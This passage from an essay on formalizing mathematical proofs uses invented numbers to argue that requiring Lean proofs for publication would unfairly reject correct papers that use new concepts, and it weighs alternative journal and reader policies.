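Their argument is strongest for results that nobody doubts, where a formal proof is useful only if people can build on it, and weaker when the theorem itself is in question. They acknowledge this for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. They found the written proof mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean code left little doubt about the result. So one can consistently want formal proofs of disputed new theorems and oppose a rush to formalize the whole literature.

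A strict requirement would reject every paper without a formal proof, including correct ones. With the invented numbers from the journal example, it would reject fewer correct papers than referees do only if formalization succeeded for more than 80% of them. AI may well push the rate past that, but the remaining failures would not be spread evenly across papers. Suppose that 180 of the 200 correct papers use familiar concepts and 20 use new ones, and that formalization succeeds for 95% of the first group and 20% of the second. The requirement would then reject 9 papers with familiar concepts and 16 with new ones. That total of 25 is lower than the referees' 40, but it includes four out of five papers with new concepts.

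Readers could impose much the same rule even if no journal announces it. Once formalization is cheap, they will be suspicious of a proof whose author has not formalized it. That suspicion is reasonable in a field that Mathlib covers well, since an attempt to formalize a correct proof would probably have succeeded. It would be unfair to someone in Leibniz's position, working with concepts that have no definitions yet, or to an author who cannot afford the computing.

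A journal could instead accept a formal proof as settling correctness, provided someone has checked the statement, and send papers without one to referees. In the example, this would reduce the number of correct papers wrongly rejected from 80 to 16, but the referees would still let through 40 wrong papers.
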